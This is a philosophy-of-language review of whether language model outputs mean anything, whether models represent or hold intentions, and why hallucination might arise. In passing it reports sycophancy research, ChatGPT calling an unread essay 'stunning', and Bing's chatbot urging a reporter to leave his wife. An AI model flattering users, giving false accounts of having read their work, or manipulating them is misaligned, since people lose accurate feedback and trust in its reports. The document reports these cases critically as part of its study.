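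Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only outside contact is through a screen that shows text and lets him reply using his brainwaves. He gradually becomes a competent user and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he has never seen or heard anything beyond the screen. This is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require ordinary senses. The example is less helpful on intentions, because Izzy clearly wants to get out and is asking for help.

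### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that the connection to the world comes from the people who wrote the training text. But they conclude that models only borrow it. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them. A model turns a prompt into an output, which a person then interprets. They write this last step as:

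r: O → Pred(W)

Here O is the set of outputs and Pred(W) is the set of propositions about the world. The reader, not the model, carries out r. People also have direct experience of the world, and the model's route includes nothing equivalent. Floridi and colleagues write that "inheritance is not possession". Using almost the same example, "Paris is the capital of France", they argue that a model learns that people say this, not that it is true.

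They think people connect words to things by perceiving and handling those things, by receiving reliable information about them, and by belonging to communities whose members can ask each other for reasons. For example, someone who says that Madrid is the capital of Spain is responsible for the claim and can be asked to justify it.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, present evidence that models develop their own grounding. In their tests, some tokens represented the surroundings and others represented speech. Models predicted a word more easily when the surroundings matched it, and the effect was larger than the two tokens' tendency to occur together could explain. The researchers traced this effect to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Disabling some of these heads in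 the middle layers made predictions worse.

Floridi and colleagues reply that the "surroundings" were also representations made by people, so the models had only learned to connect one kind of representation with another. This is a fair objection to the tests that used only text, but it is less convincing for images, since a camera's picture of Madrid depends on how Madrid looks, whatever anyone says about it. Floridi and colleagues answer that a camera file still isn't the rich experience that people have. That may be true, but it is a point about the mind of the person or system using the word rather than about what connects the word to the city.

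Their view also has trouble explaining why a person who has never been to Madrid can refer to it but a model can't. By their own account, reading reliable documents can connect a person to a city. A model's training data includes such documents too, so its lack of contact with Madrid can't be what sets it apart from that person. The difference would have to be that people have experience of other things, or that they are responsible for what they say.

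Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a model's output has derived meaning, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. They say the output has this meaning because training makes the model sensitive to which strings people can understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model produces new texts instead of preserving existing ones as a photocopier does. They also imagine a language with the same sentences as English, each used as often as in English, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that language would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning at all.

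This is a problem for Lederman and Mahowald's claim about sensitivity, but not for externalism, which predicts such cases. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why identical models on Earth and Twin Earth couldn't refer to different liquids by "water", if models can refer at all.

### Meaning from a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on reference. The term "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine can exist. People who know what a postage stamp is can recognise very unusual ones, such as stamps made of clear glass or, for intelligent ants, pheromones, because they know that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role, which is how it relates to other concepts, as "stamp" does to payment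 and delivery.

Text contains traces of these roles because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Training on text alone doesn't rule out that a model has learned the roles, so researchers have to find out by studying how its internal states relate to each other.

They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. But the question about "Madrid" is whether it refers, and roles explain reference least well for names. For Luke, the role of "Peano" was to name the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. That description fits Gödel, but Luke was still referring to Peano. A word's role and history can work together, though. The role of "Madrid" would explain why someone can infer from the sentence that Spain's capital isn't Barcelona, and its history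 would explain which city the sentence is about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a role isn't enough to give a word its meaning, even a logical word like "and". "A and B" is true only if A is true and B is true. An electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, but it could represent anything with two states. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B are propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that models don't express any. So this objection won't persuade anyone who rejected their argument about intentions. The example does show that a small pattern fits many things. But Piantadosi and Hill rely on a vast network of relations, and a richer structure can fit fewer things, as with Søgaard's radio, which matches colour words to colours.

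### Meaning from function

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain how a model's internal states could represent the world, not just how its words inherit a history. As Rhee summarises their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information, which makes carrying it the state's function.

Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke has no function. A smoke alarm has the function of indicating fire, so it is wrong when burnt toast sets it off. An engineer gave the alarm its function, but evolution and learning can produce functions without a designer. Requiring a function answers the objection that most effects don't represent their causes, because most effects weren't selected to carry information about their causes.

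Pretraining keeps whatever helps a model predict text, so an internal state that makes "Madrid" likely after "the capital of Spain is" might only have the function of tracking what people write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can add a connection to the facts. If people prefer "Madrid" to "Barcelona" because Madrid is the capital, then the state survives partly because of a fact about Spain. For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière think models with this kind of post-training are especially good candidates for referential grounding. According to Floridi and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that pretraining alone might be enough in limited domains. They don't think training on images is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

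Schüle disagrees. He thinks post-training controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations, and he notes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. But on a theory where a state's function depends on why training kept it, a state can acquire a new function without changing much.

A more serious difficulty is that raters don't only reward truth. Stone and Stojnić cite research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which found that raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports their own mistake. A state selected in this way might have the function of pleasing raters. This makes little difference for the capital of Spain, since most raters know the answer. But post-training may add no connection to the world for obscure facts that raters don't check.

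Even if the theory succeeds, it doesn't establish that models understand language, know what they mean or perform linguistic acts. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim any of these.

### Meaning from convention

Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Training rewards particular texts, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts that express a particular proposition. But they argue that a sentence can be meaningful without such intentions, even when a person produces it.

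Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, even though the speaker never intended to say anything about rats. In another example, a doctor points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", unaware that the patient has swapped rooms and that his watch has stopped. A nurse who gives the medication to the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed the instruction.

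Stone and Stojnić use psychological models of speech to explain what determines which word someone has used, if intentions don't. In these models, a concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the speaker says the most active one. This process is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. The selected entry has a history that leads back through other speakers to the word's origin. For example, "racket" in the tennis sense goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

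Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also pick up words from people's text and select among them, so "Madrid" in the chatbot's answer is the ordinary English word with its ordinary meaning. They compare this to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Both this theory and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's predict that Sita said something false, because she intended the animal and also selected the word for the animal. Her case therefore can't decide between them. The slip about rats is a better test, because there the intention and the selected word differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conventions limit what a speaker can mean by a word. But if convention alone makes "rats" mean rats in the slip, the speaker didn't need to intend to talk about rats.

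Stone and Stojnić also think that rules of language, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. They support this with an odd sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense. If listeners were simply working out what the speaker intended, they should choose Thatcher.

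These rules apply only once something settles whether the second half of a sentence describes a reaction or a comparison. In a person, that might be an intention or an earlier stage of language processing, but in a model it would have to be something in the text or the model's internal states. Stone and Stojnić cite experiments showing that models distinguish word senses, but their evidence about relations between clauses is mainly the coherence of ChatGPT's replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may therefore be right that some outputs, such as the one about the red glasses, have no definite meaning, but it wouldn't follow that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has none.

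New names test any theory based on history. Lederman and Mahowald describe asking GPT-4 to rename a historical figure. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, and appears to be Robespierre. The name had no earlier use, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes the same text while trying to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, and getting the facts wrong. They say the text is still about Robespierre. This intuition is less secure than the one about rats, since many people would say the friend had described Barras badly.

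Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that, by their standard, even a simple program that stitched together sentences from a database would produce meaningful language. They think this is an advantage, because people can then criticise a chatbot's statements without first deciding whether it has a mind. In 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that an essay was "stunning" without having opened it. Calling such replies false or misleading seems to assume that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the criticism applies to the meaning readers supply.

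### Thinking without senses

Chalmers claims that a being without senses could think. He is replying to the argument that language models can't think because they lack senses. His claim bears on whether something that had never seen, heard or touched anything could have thoughts about Madrid.

Chalmers starts with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna about a man created floating in the air, who can't see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that the man would still be aware that he exists. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses. He argues that we can conceive of such a being proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

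He then looks for such a reason, considering whether all concepts are partly made of sensory representations or all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings or body. Chalmers finds good evidence that some thought is like this, but not that all of it is. He admits that his arguments are brief and that someone might still discover a hidden link between thought and sensing. The argument also depends on inferring what is possible from what is conceivable, which some philosophers reject.

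A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, but arguably not about Madrid as such. In Chalmers's example, a pure thinker with no connection to Barack Obama could at most think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics". If the thinker could also receive and produce text, it could read about Obama and start to think about him, as people do when they learn about someone from a newspaper, because the text provides the causal connection. The same would apply to Madrid.

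This doesn't show that language models think. Chalmers stipulates that his imagined beings can think and takes them to be conscious, and language models may differ from them in either respect. He answers only the objection that models lack senses, and says that objections based on consciousness or communicative intent need separate answers.

### Where the positions conflict

The table shows what each position implies about the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the system that produces it and the system's mind. Cappelen and Dever's row is based on their 2025 book. According to Stone and Stojnić, the book describes ChatGPT as a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

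| Position | The sentence | The system | The mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless, but readers supply a meaning | Asserts nothing | Lacks the necessary intentions, even implicit ones |
| Floridi and colleagues | Depends on human authors and readers for its meaning | Has no grounding of its own | Lacks experience and understanding |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | "Madrid" may well refer to the city | Left open | Left open |
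| Piantadosi and Hill | Meaningful through the roles of its concepts | Has some intent | Has partly human-like concepts |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can be meaningful if internal states have the right function | No claim that it performs linguistic acts | No claim that it understands |
| Stone and Stojnić | Meaningful by convention | Probably has no communicative intentions | Not needed for the sentence to be meaningful |
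| Cappelen and Dever | Meaningful | Makes assertions | Has beliefs and desires |
| Chalmers | Could refer without senses | Left open | Lack of senses doesn't rule out thought |

Some of these papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Floridi and colleagues say that people give the sentence its connection to Madrid, and Stone and Stojnić could agree, since they don't claim that the model made it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do disagree with Stone and Stojnić about the same sentence. The slips of the tongue support Stone and Stojnić, at least for sentences as unambiguous as this one. But a meaningful sentence is weak evidence that the model means anything by it. That depends on whether models have intentions.

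Rhee takes reference to be a profile made up of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social uses, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge what they are referring to by what they can do. Someone who is talking about Madrid can usually tell the city from the football club Real Madrid, accept a correction and carry on the conversation. A model can have only the parts of this profile that leave traces in language, so Rhee calls any reference it has derivative.

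If reference has many parts, it seems natural to say that a system can have more or less of it. Piantadosi and Hill say something similar about meaning, noting that people's concept of water became richer when they discovered that water is H₂O, but hadn't been meaningless before. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) assesses grounding relative to a context, a type of meaning and a set of cases. A claim about a text-only model might cover which inferences it draws across a set of language tasks, while a claim about a model with images might cover which things a word picks out across a set of pictures. A model could then be well grounded for "Madrid" in one respect and poorly grounded in another.

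This usefully describes how well a model can use a name, but Luke's case is a problem for it as a theory of reference. He had read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. His profile was almost empty, yet he referred to Peano as fully as any historian of mathematics does. Understanding of Madrid may come in degrees, but what "Madrid" refers to depends on the history of the word.

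## Do language models represent intentions, and do they have any?

If a sentence about Madrid can be meaningful without anyone meaning it, then we can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model that produced it was trying to inform anyone. To tell, we need to know whether the model represents what a writer was trying to do, and whether it has aims of its own that explain its words. People, too, can represent an aim without having it. A novelist can work out what a murderer wants, and use this to decide what the murderer says next, without wanting to kill anyone.

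### Inferring the author from the text

Bender and Koller pointed out that training text doesn't contain writers' intents. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, agrees, but argues that models learn to represent intents because this helps them predict text. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so a model that predicts the next words well has to predict what else such an unusual author would believe.

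Andreas treats writing as a chain. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I because of them, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) → I → U

The training data contain only U. But the earlier links affect U, so a model that can partly infer them from the start of a document can better predict the rest.

To show how this works, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes, and nothing in the article names the author's type. The best prediction of the next statement is then an average over the possible authors, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

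p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author)

To see how quickly the weights change, assume that the three types are equally common, that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and that authors pick each statement at random from those they believe.

| Article so far | A-type author | B-type author | O-type author | Next statement comes from set A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
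| One statement from set A | 67% | 0% | 33% | 83% |
| Two statements from set A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Two from set A, then one from set B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An A-type author is twice as likely as an O-type author to write a statement from set A, so each such statement doubles the odds that the author is A-type. A single statement from set B rules out an A-type author.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of this kind. The articles the network generated matched the mixture of authors, with 31% consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement, this accuracy is about as high as possible under the assumptions above, because an O-type author will occasionally write five statements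 in a row from the same set. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

The network models a population of authors, and it can act like one of them once the text, or a researcher, has determined which one. Andreas doesn't conclude that the network itself has communicative intent. As a whole it clearly has none, since one article it generates can contradict the next. It also doesn't start with any beliefs to express. If it happens to pick "sentient" after "rutabagas are", it then continues as an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient.

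### Evidence from real text

Andreas describes a similar result from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network never received the star ratings, yet one unit's activation predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network generate favourable or hostile reviews. However, a reviewer's attitude is a very simple part of an intention, and words like "terrible" reveal it directly.

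In a second case, Belinda Li and colleagues studied models that had processed laboratory instructions. When they edited a model's representation of a full beaker so that it represented an empty one, the model never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. Andreas treats this as a representation of what the writer believes. It could equally be a representation of the beaker itself, since the two would have the same effect unless the writer was mistaken about the beaker.

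The third case is about goals. Stephanie Lin and colleagues collected questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave any facts about the questions. So the model had some ability to answer truthfully that it used only when the context suggested a truthful author.

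Andreas calls all of these "narrow slices" of beliefs and intentions, and notes that models often lose track of the author. For example, given a sentence whose writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, GPT-3 added that she always made it for them when they were a child, which no author with consistent beliefs would write.

### What does the sender want?

*They Infer What You Meant*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, tests more directly whether a model represents a person's purpose. Each message in its experiments first shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism, then presents something the sender has made ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.").

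Kwon wrote eight versions of each kind of opening and used them in 120 messages. He then used a probe to identify the sender's wish from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, just before it replied. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth. As a control, Kwon trained a "bag-of-words" classifier, which receives the words of a message without their order. It scored 48%, about the same as guessing, so the vocabulary of the openings didn't reveal the sender's wish. The probe scored 74% on the model's sixth layer and 100% on its 24th.

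The probe did almost as well (99%) on versions of Qwen and Llama that had only been pretrained. This supports Andreas's prediction that learning to predict text is enough for a model to represent what writers want.

The control rules out shared words but not shared meaning. "Be blunt" and "don't spare my feelings" have no words in common, but if a model represents them as similar phrases, the probe would succeed even if the model represented nothing about the sender. Kwon's second experiment partly addresses this. The senders never stated a wish, but mentioned, for example, that the thing was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored between 87% and 95% on six models. But the bag-of-words classifier reached 65%, so this time the wording revealed part of the answer.

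Although the probe identified the sender's wish perfectly, Qwen's replies often didn't reflect it. When senders wanted recognition, only 65% of replies avoided unrequested feedback. Kwon then tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. A vector taken from a probe raised the share to 98%, while random vectors of the same size had a smaller effect. Telling the model what the sender wanted worked nearly as well (93%).

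The steering results have several weaknesses:

- Only three of the six models showed a clear improvement, because the others already gave little unrequested feedback.
- The vector that worked came from a later layer, which Kwon found by searching, and not from the layer where the probe did best.
- On one Qwen model, steering also cut feedback from 77% to 7% when senders had *asked* for it.
- With a different pair of wishes, wanting to be heard and wanting help, random vectors changed the replies about as much as the learned one.

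Kwon argues that the vector isn't just a switch for feedback, because it is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. Even so, a change that removes criticism from replies to people who asked for it is weak evidence that the model was acting on what the sender wanted. The evidence from probing that models represent a sender's wishes is much stronger than the evidence from steering that they use this representation.

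### What a probe can establish

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, and good controls make it less likely that the probe relied on surface features. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe could identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But as with Jin and Rinard's robot, the probe might have computed this from a record of the moves. That explanation becomes much less likely if researchers edit the activations to change the colour of a piece and the model's moves then fit the altered board.

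Even then, it may be unclear what kind of state the researchers have found. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers separates the search for concepts from the search for attitudes. In The Decoder's summary, a system can represent a bridge, but whether it believes that the bridge is red or wants to win is a separate question. A state that represents "wants praise" might also concern the user, a character in a story or the model itself. Kwon's labels described the senders' wishes, so the probe couldn't have shown what the model wanted.

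Similar attitudes are also hard to tell apart with probes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action. Throughout a trial, a defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent but not bet money on it. To tell belief from acceptance, we would change the evidence or the stakes and see whether the lawyer's behaviour changed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models should start from the models' behaviour in many settings.

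Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model has an aim, because a model trained on human writing may well produce what someone with that aim would write, whether or not it has the aim. The best evidence would therefore combine behavioural tests with study of the model's internal states, by finding a state that guides behaviour across many settings and showing that removing it changes that behaviour in the expected way.

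### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because a writer who thinks only about the next word will often reach the end of a line and find that no sensible word rhymes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude writes couplets. They replaced parts of the model with simpler parts that imitate them, which let them trace how internal features affect one another. They found that features for possible rhyming words were active before Claude reached the end of the line and influenced the words leading up to it.

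According to Friedman and Duede, the philosopher Iwan Williams compared these features with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. Williams also considered "function vectors", internal states that carry a task from examples in the prompt to a new case. The task might be giving the opposite of a word.

| Property of intentions | What Williams found |
|---|---|
| They have the function of bringing about what they represent | Plausibly present |
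| They can concern the future | Present, at least ten tokens ahead |
| They can be abstract, so that different actions would fulfil them | Present |
| They commit the agent and resist being reconsidered | Doubtful |
| They fit together with the agent's other plans | Only partly present |

The doubt about commitment comes from cases in which Claude was going to end a line with one word, such as "hat", but an alternative, such as "cat", still influenced the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep backup plans in mind. Someone might choose a restaurant partly because there is another next door in case it is full, but still intend to eat at the first.

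This is good evidence that models can aim at something beyond the next token. However, a plan to end on "hat" is a plan about words, and people can plan words without trying to tell anyone anything, as they do when solving a crossword.

### Goals in agents

A coding agent is a language model that can also edit files, run programs and see the results. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein describe such agents as striking new evidence. The agents divide a task into parts, often writing the plan down first, then test their code and change the plan when a test fails. If an agent tries one fix, sees it fail and tries a different one, the goal of passing the test explains both attempts.

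Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a formal definition of intention based on an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another, and used it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour. A similar experiment would check whether a coding agent still edits a file when the program already passes every test. If it doesn't, passing the tests was probably its reason for editing.

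Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it an open question whether agents have desires. One of their three reasons is that the user sets the goal. That objection seems weak, because employees who carry out a manager's instructions still act intentionally. Another is that agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. But people with severe amnesia have intentions too, and a developer can give an agent a file for its notes.

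The third reason is more serious. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent, and they may conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current post-training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. If slightly rewording a request leads to quite different behaviour, it is hard to say what the agent was trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

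A chatbot that seems to pursue different aims in different conversations might still have intentions, in one of two ways. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to write a good poem and another wants to win at chess. Or a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the behaviour in all of them. The second explanation needs independent evidence, because almost anything a chatbot outputs could be an attempt to please someone.

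### The case against

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a person, Bob, with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks each of them which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, has an idea of what she wants to know, and means to change what she believes. BOT does not know that anyone is there. Its model produces likely continuations of text, and a hidden prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. Shanahan argues that such a system has no communicative intent, and that no internal mechanism produced by training could give it any, because a sequence predictor is the wrong kind of thing to have it.

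Researchers can test part of this argument. Shanahan writes that BOT has no understanding of what the user wants to know, whereas Kwon's results suggest that even small models represent some of what users want. The rest depends on how we describe the system. A pretrained model does only predict sequences, but that description leaves open how it predicts them. Andreas's network did so by tracking who was likely to be writing. Shanahan and Andreas still largely agree about a bare model. For Andreas, the aims it represents belong to possible authors and not to the model as a whole.

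Shanahan also leaves open the possibility that a larger system built on a language model could have beliefs or intentions. He says such a system would need some way of checking its words against the world or against what other people say, which BOT lacks. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message has a limited version of this.

A language model produces output only when prompted, as Sahlgren and Carlsson point out in discussing the octopus, but this doesn't seem to rule out intentions. A witness who speaks only when questioned can still intend to tell the truth or to mislead the jury. And a coding agent can continue for many steps after a single request, with its own earlier output and the results of its actions as the next prompt.

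Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a robot doorman that sees someone carrying heavy boxes, hears the person shout "door!" and opens the door. They think it would be strange to deny that the robot understood. As systems become more complex, they expect people to explain them in terms of wishes and intents because simpler explanations will be too cumbersome. Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

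### The case for beliefs and desires

Interpretationism, a view some philosophers hold, says that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behavior is well explained by beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a version from Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses what follows for language models if interpretationism is right. A system could then have beliefs and desires without being conscious or having any particular kind of internal state.

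Other theories require internal representations that cause behaviour, but machines could qualify under many of these too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a wide range of theories and concludes that most allow beliefs and desires in "language agents", systems that combine a language model with stored beliefs and plans written in ordinary language. This conclusion is about the whole system and may not hold for the model alone. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It finds no decisive argument that language models lack mental states altogether, and accepts everyday talk of their beliefs and desires as long as the terms are meant in an undemanding sense and further evidence could overturn the claims.

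In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids choosing between these theories by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desire is defined in the same way. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist's definition of belief without the claim that it captures real belief. Congdon adds that Chalmers readily accepts that he is only defining a term, not making a substantive claim about language models.

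Chalmers attributes these states to a "virtual entity" tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the trained model or the computer it runs on. This resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's first answer to the problem of instability. If two conversations involve two quasi-agents, their different answers are no more puzzling than a disagreement between two people. But this answer doesn't help when a chatbot contradicts itself within a single conversation.

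Quasi-desires may be enough to explain a model's behaviour, even though they can't show that it means what it says in the way a person does. If a chatbot consistently acts as though it wants to sound helpful, that tendency can help explain a false answer, whether or not the desire is real.

### Would any of this satisfy Grice?

On Grice's account, a speaker who tells someone something intends to make the listener believe it by getting the listener to recognise that intention. To do this, a model would need an aim about what the user believes, that aim would have to shape its words, and the model would have to rely on the user recognising that aim. None of the experiments above tests for all of this. Kwon's models represented the sender's wishes, and Claude planned a rhyme, but neither result involves an intention about what a reader should believe.

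Suppose a coding agent finds a bug. If it reports the bug to a user who doesn't know about it, but not to one who has already seen it, that is some evidence that the agent aims to inform the user. To meet Grice's full standard, the agent would also have to treat telling the user about the bug differently from leaving an error log where the user will find it. Telling a detective who did it differs from leaving a handkerchief at the scene in the same way.

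In the looser sense, communicative intent is trying to bring something about with an utterance, which is an easier standard to meet. A coding agent that asks the user for a missing password, waits for it and then uses it to continue the task can reasonably be said to have meant its question in this sense. Those who think intent requires consciousness will disagree. So will those who think the agent must have chosen its own aim, but people also mean the questions they ask on someone else's behalf.

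Pretraining and post-training probably contribute different things to such aims. Kwon's results suggest that pretraining is enough for a model to represent other people's wishes. But a model fresh from pretraining takes on the aims of whatever author the text implies, so it has no obvious aims that last from one document to the next. Post-training makes one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant, likely in nearly every context. Shanahan considers this only a slight change to a model of human text, but a slight change can have a large effect. Andreas made a model of three types of author write mostly like one of them by setting a single internal state.

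The evidence for this division of labour is still indirect. The Anthropic researchers studied Claude's rhymes after it had been through post-training, so they couldn't tell at which stage it had learned to plan. Kwon tested whether base models represented the sender's wish, but measured replies only in post-trained models.

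## Why would missing intent lead to hallucination?

A pocket calculator has no communicative intent, yet its answers are almost always right. So even if a language model intends nothing by its output, it takes a further argument to show that the output will often be false. There are three versions of that argument, which differ in what they take to be missing:

- The training data contain expressions without the intents behind them. Later authors drew this version from Bender and Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning.
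- The training data contain expressions without the states of the world they describe. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, tries to prove this version.
- The model has no aim of telling the truth. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued this in 2024.

Only the argument about aims concerns the model's own intentions. The other two are about what text leaves out, and would apply equally to a model that had intentions.

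### Does the model need to know what writers meant?

Bender and Koller were writing about understanding, and mostly later authors turned their argument into an account of hallucination. Bouyamourn cites them, along with two later papers, for the suggestion that models hallucinate because they "do not interpret training inputs semantically". Bender also made the connection herself in 2022, when she and Chirag Shah wrote that language models make things up because nobody designed them to put a body of information into words.

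Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, gives a recent version of this argument. Models have no direct access to the intentions behind the texts they learn from, and reflect them only indirectly, through texts that people wrote for a purpose. Sharoff's example of what can go wrong is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told a New York Times reporter that it had fallen in love with him and urged him to leave his wife. But that isn't really a factual error. Sharoff explains hallucination differently, saying that models work entirely within language and nothing forces language to match the world. Shah and Bender's explanation is also more about missing information than missing intents.

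The explanation tends to shift in this way for a good reason. Bender and Koller themselves warned that intents aren't the same as truths, because speakers make mistakes and lie. Suppose a model's training data came with a perfect record of what every writer meant, and one web page gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July because its author had misread a form. The record would show that the author sincerely meant 3 July, so the model would have the intent right but the birthday wrong. If no page mentioned the birthday, a record of intents wouldn't help.

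Such a record would prevent some errors by distinguishing sincere reports from jokes, lies and fiction, which a model could then give less weight. But a sincere report is only reliable if its author is also well informed, and the record wouldn't show that. Knowing what users mean would help too. If someone asks about one Adam Kalai and the model answers about another, its answer is false because it misread the question. Misreading is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-V3's answers, though, since it gave three different dates in three attempts at the same question.

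A model can also learn facts without learning anyone's intents. For example, a computer could generate a table of birthdays from hospital records. Nobody would have meant anything by any particular row, but a model that learned the table would give the right dates.

### Does the model need to know what the world is like?

Bouyamourn's version uses states of the world instead of intents, so it avoids the problem of sincere but mistaken authors. It has three parts:

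- *Strings.* L is the set of grammatical strings of a language, and ℓ is any one of them.
- *A reference map.* R takes each string to the state of the world it describes, written R(ℓ).
- *A valuation.* V assigns 1 to a state of the world if it obtains and 0 if it doesn't. V₀ is the valuation for the actual world.

A string is true if the state it describes actually obtains:

V₀[R(ℓ)] = 1

For example, R takes "Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election" to the state of Biden having won, and V₀ assigns that state 1.

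A language model has a training corpus C and a prompt P. In Bouyamourn's simplified description, it outputs the string that it estimates to be most probable:

ŷ = argmax f̂(x | C, P)

Here f̂ is the probability the model has learned for a string x, "argmax" picks the string with the highest probability, and ŷ is the output. Neither R nor V₀ appears in the formula. Bouyamourn concludes that truth is not *identified*. In statistics, a quantity is not identified if different values of it would fit the data equally well, so that no amount of data can determine it. "Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election" could therefore be the most probable string for some prompt, even though Biden won.

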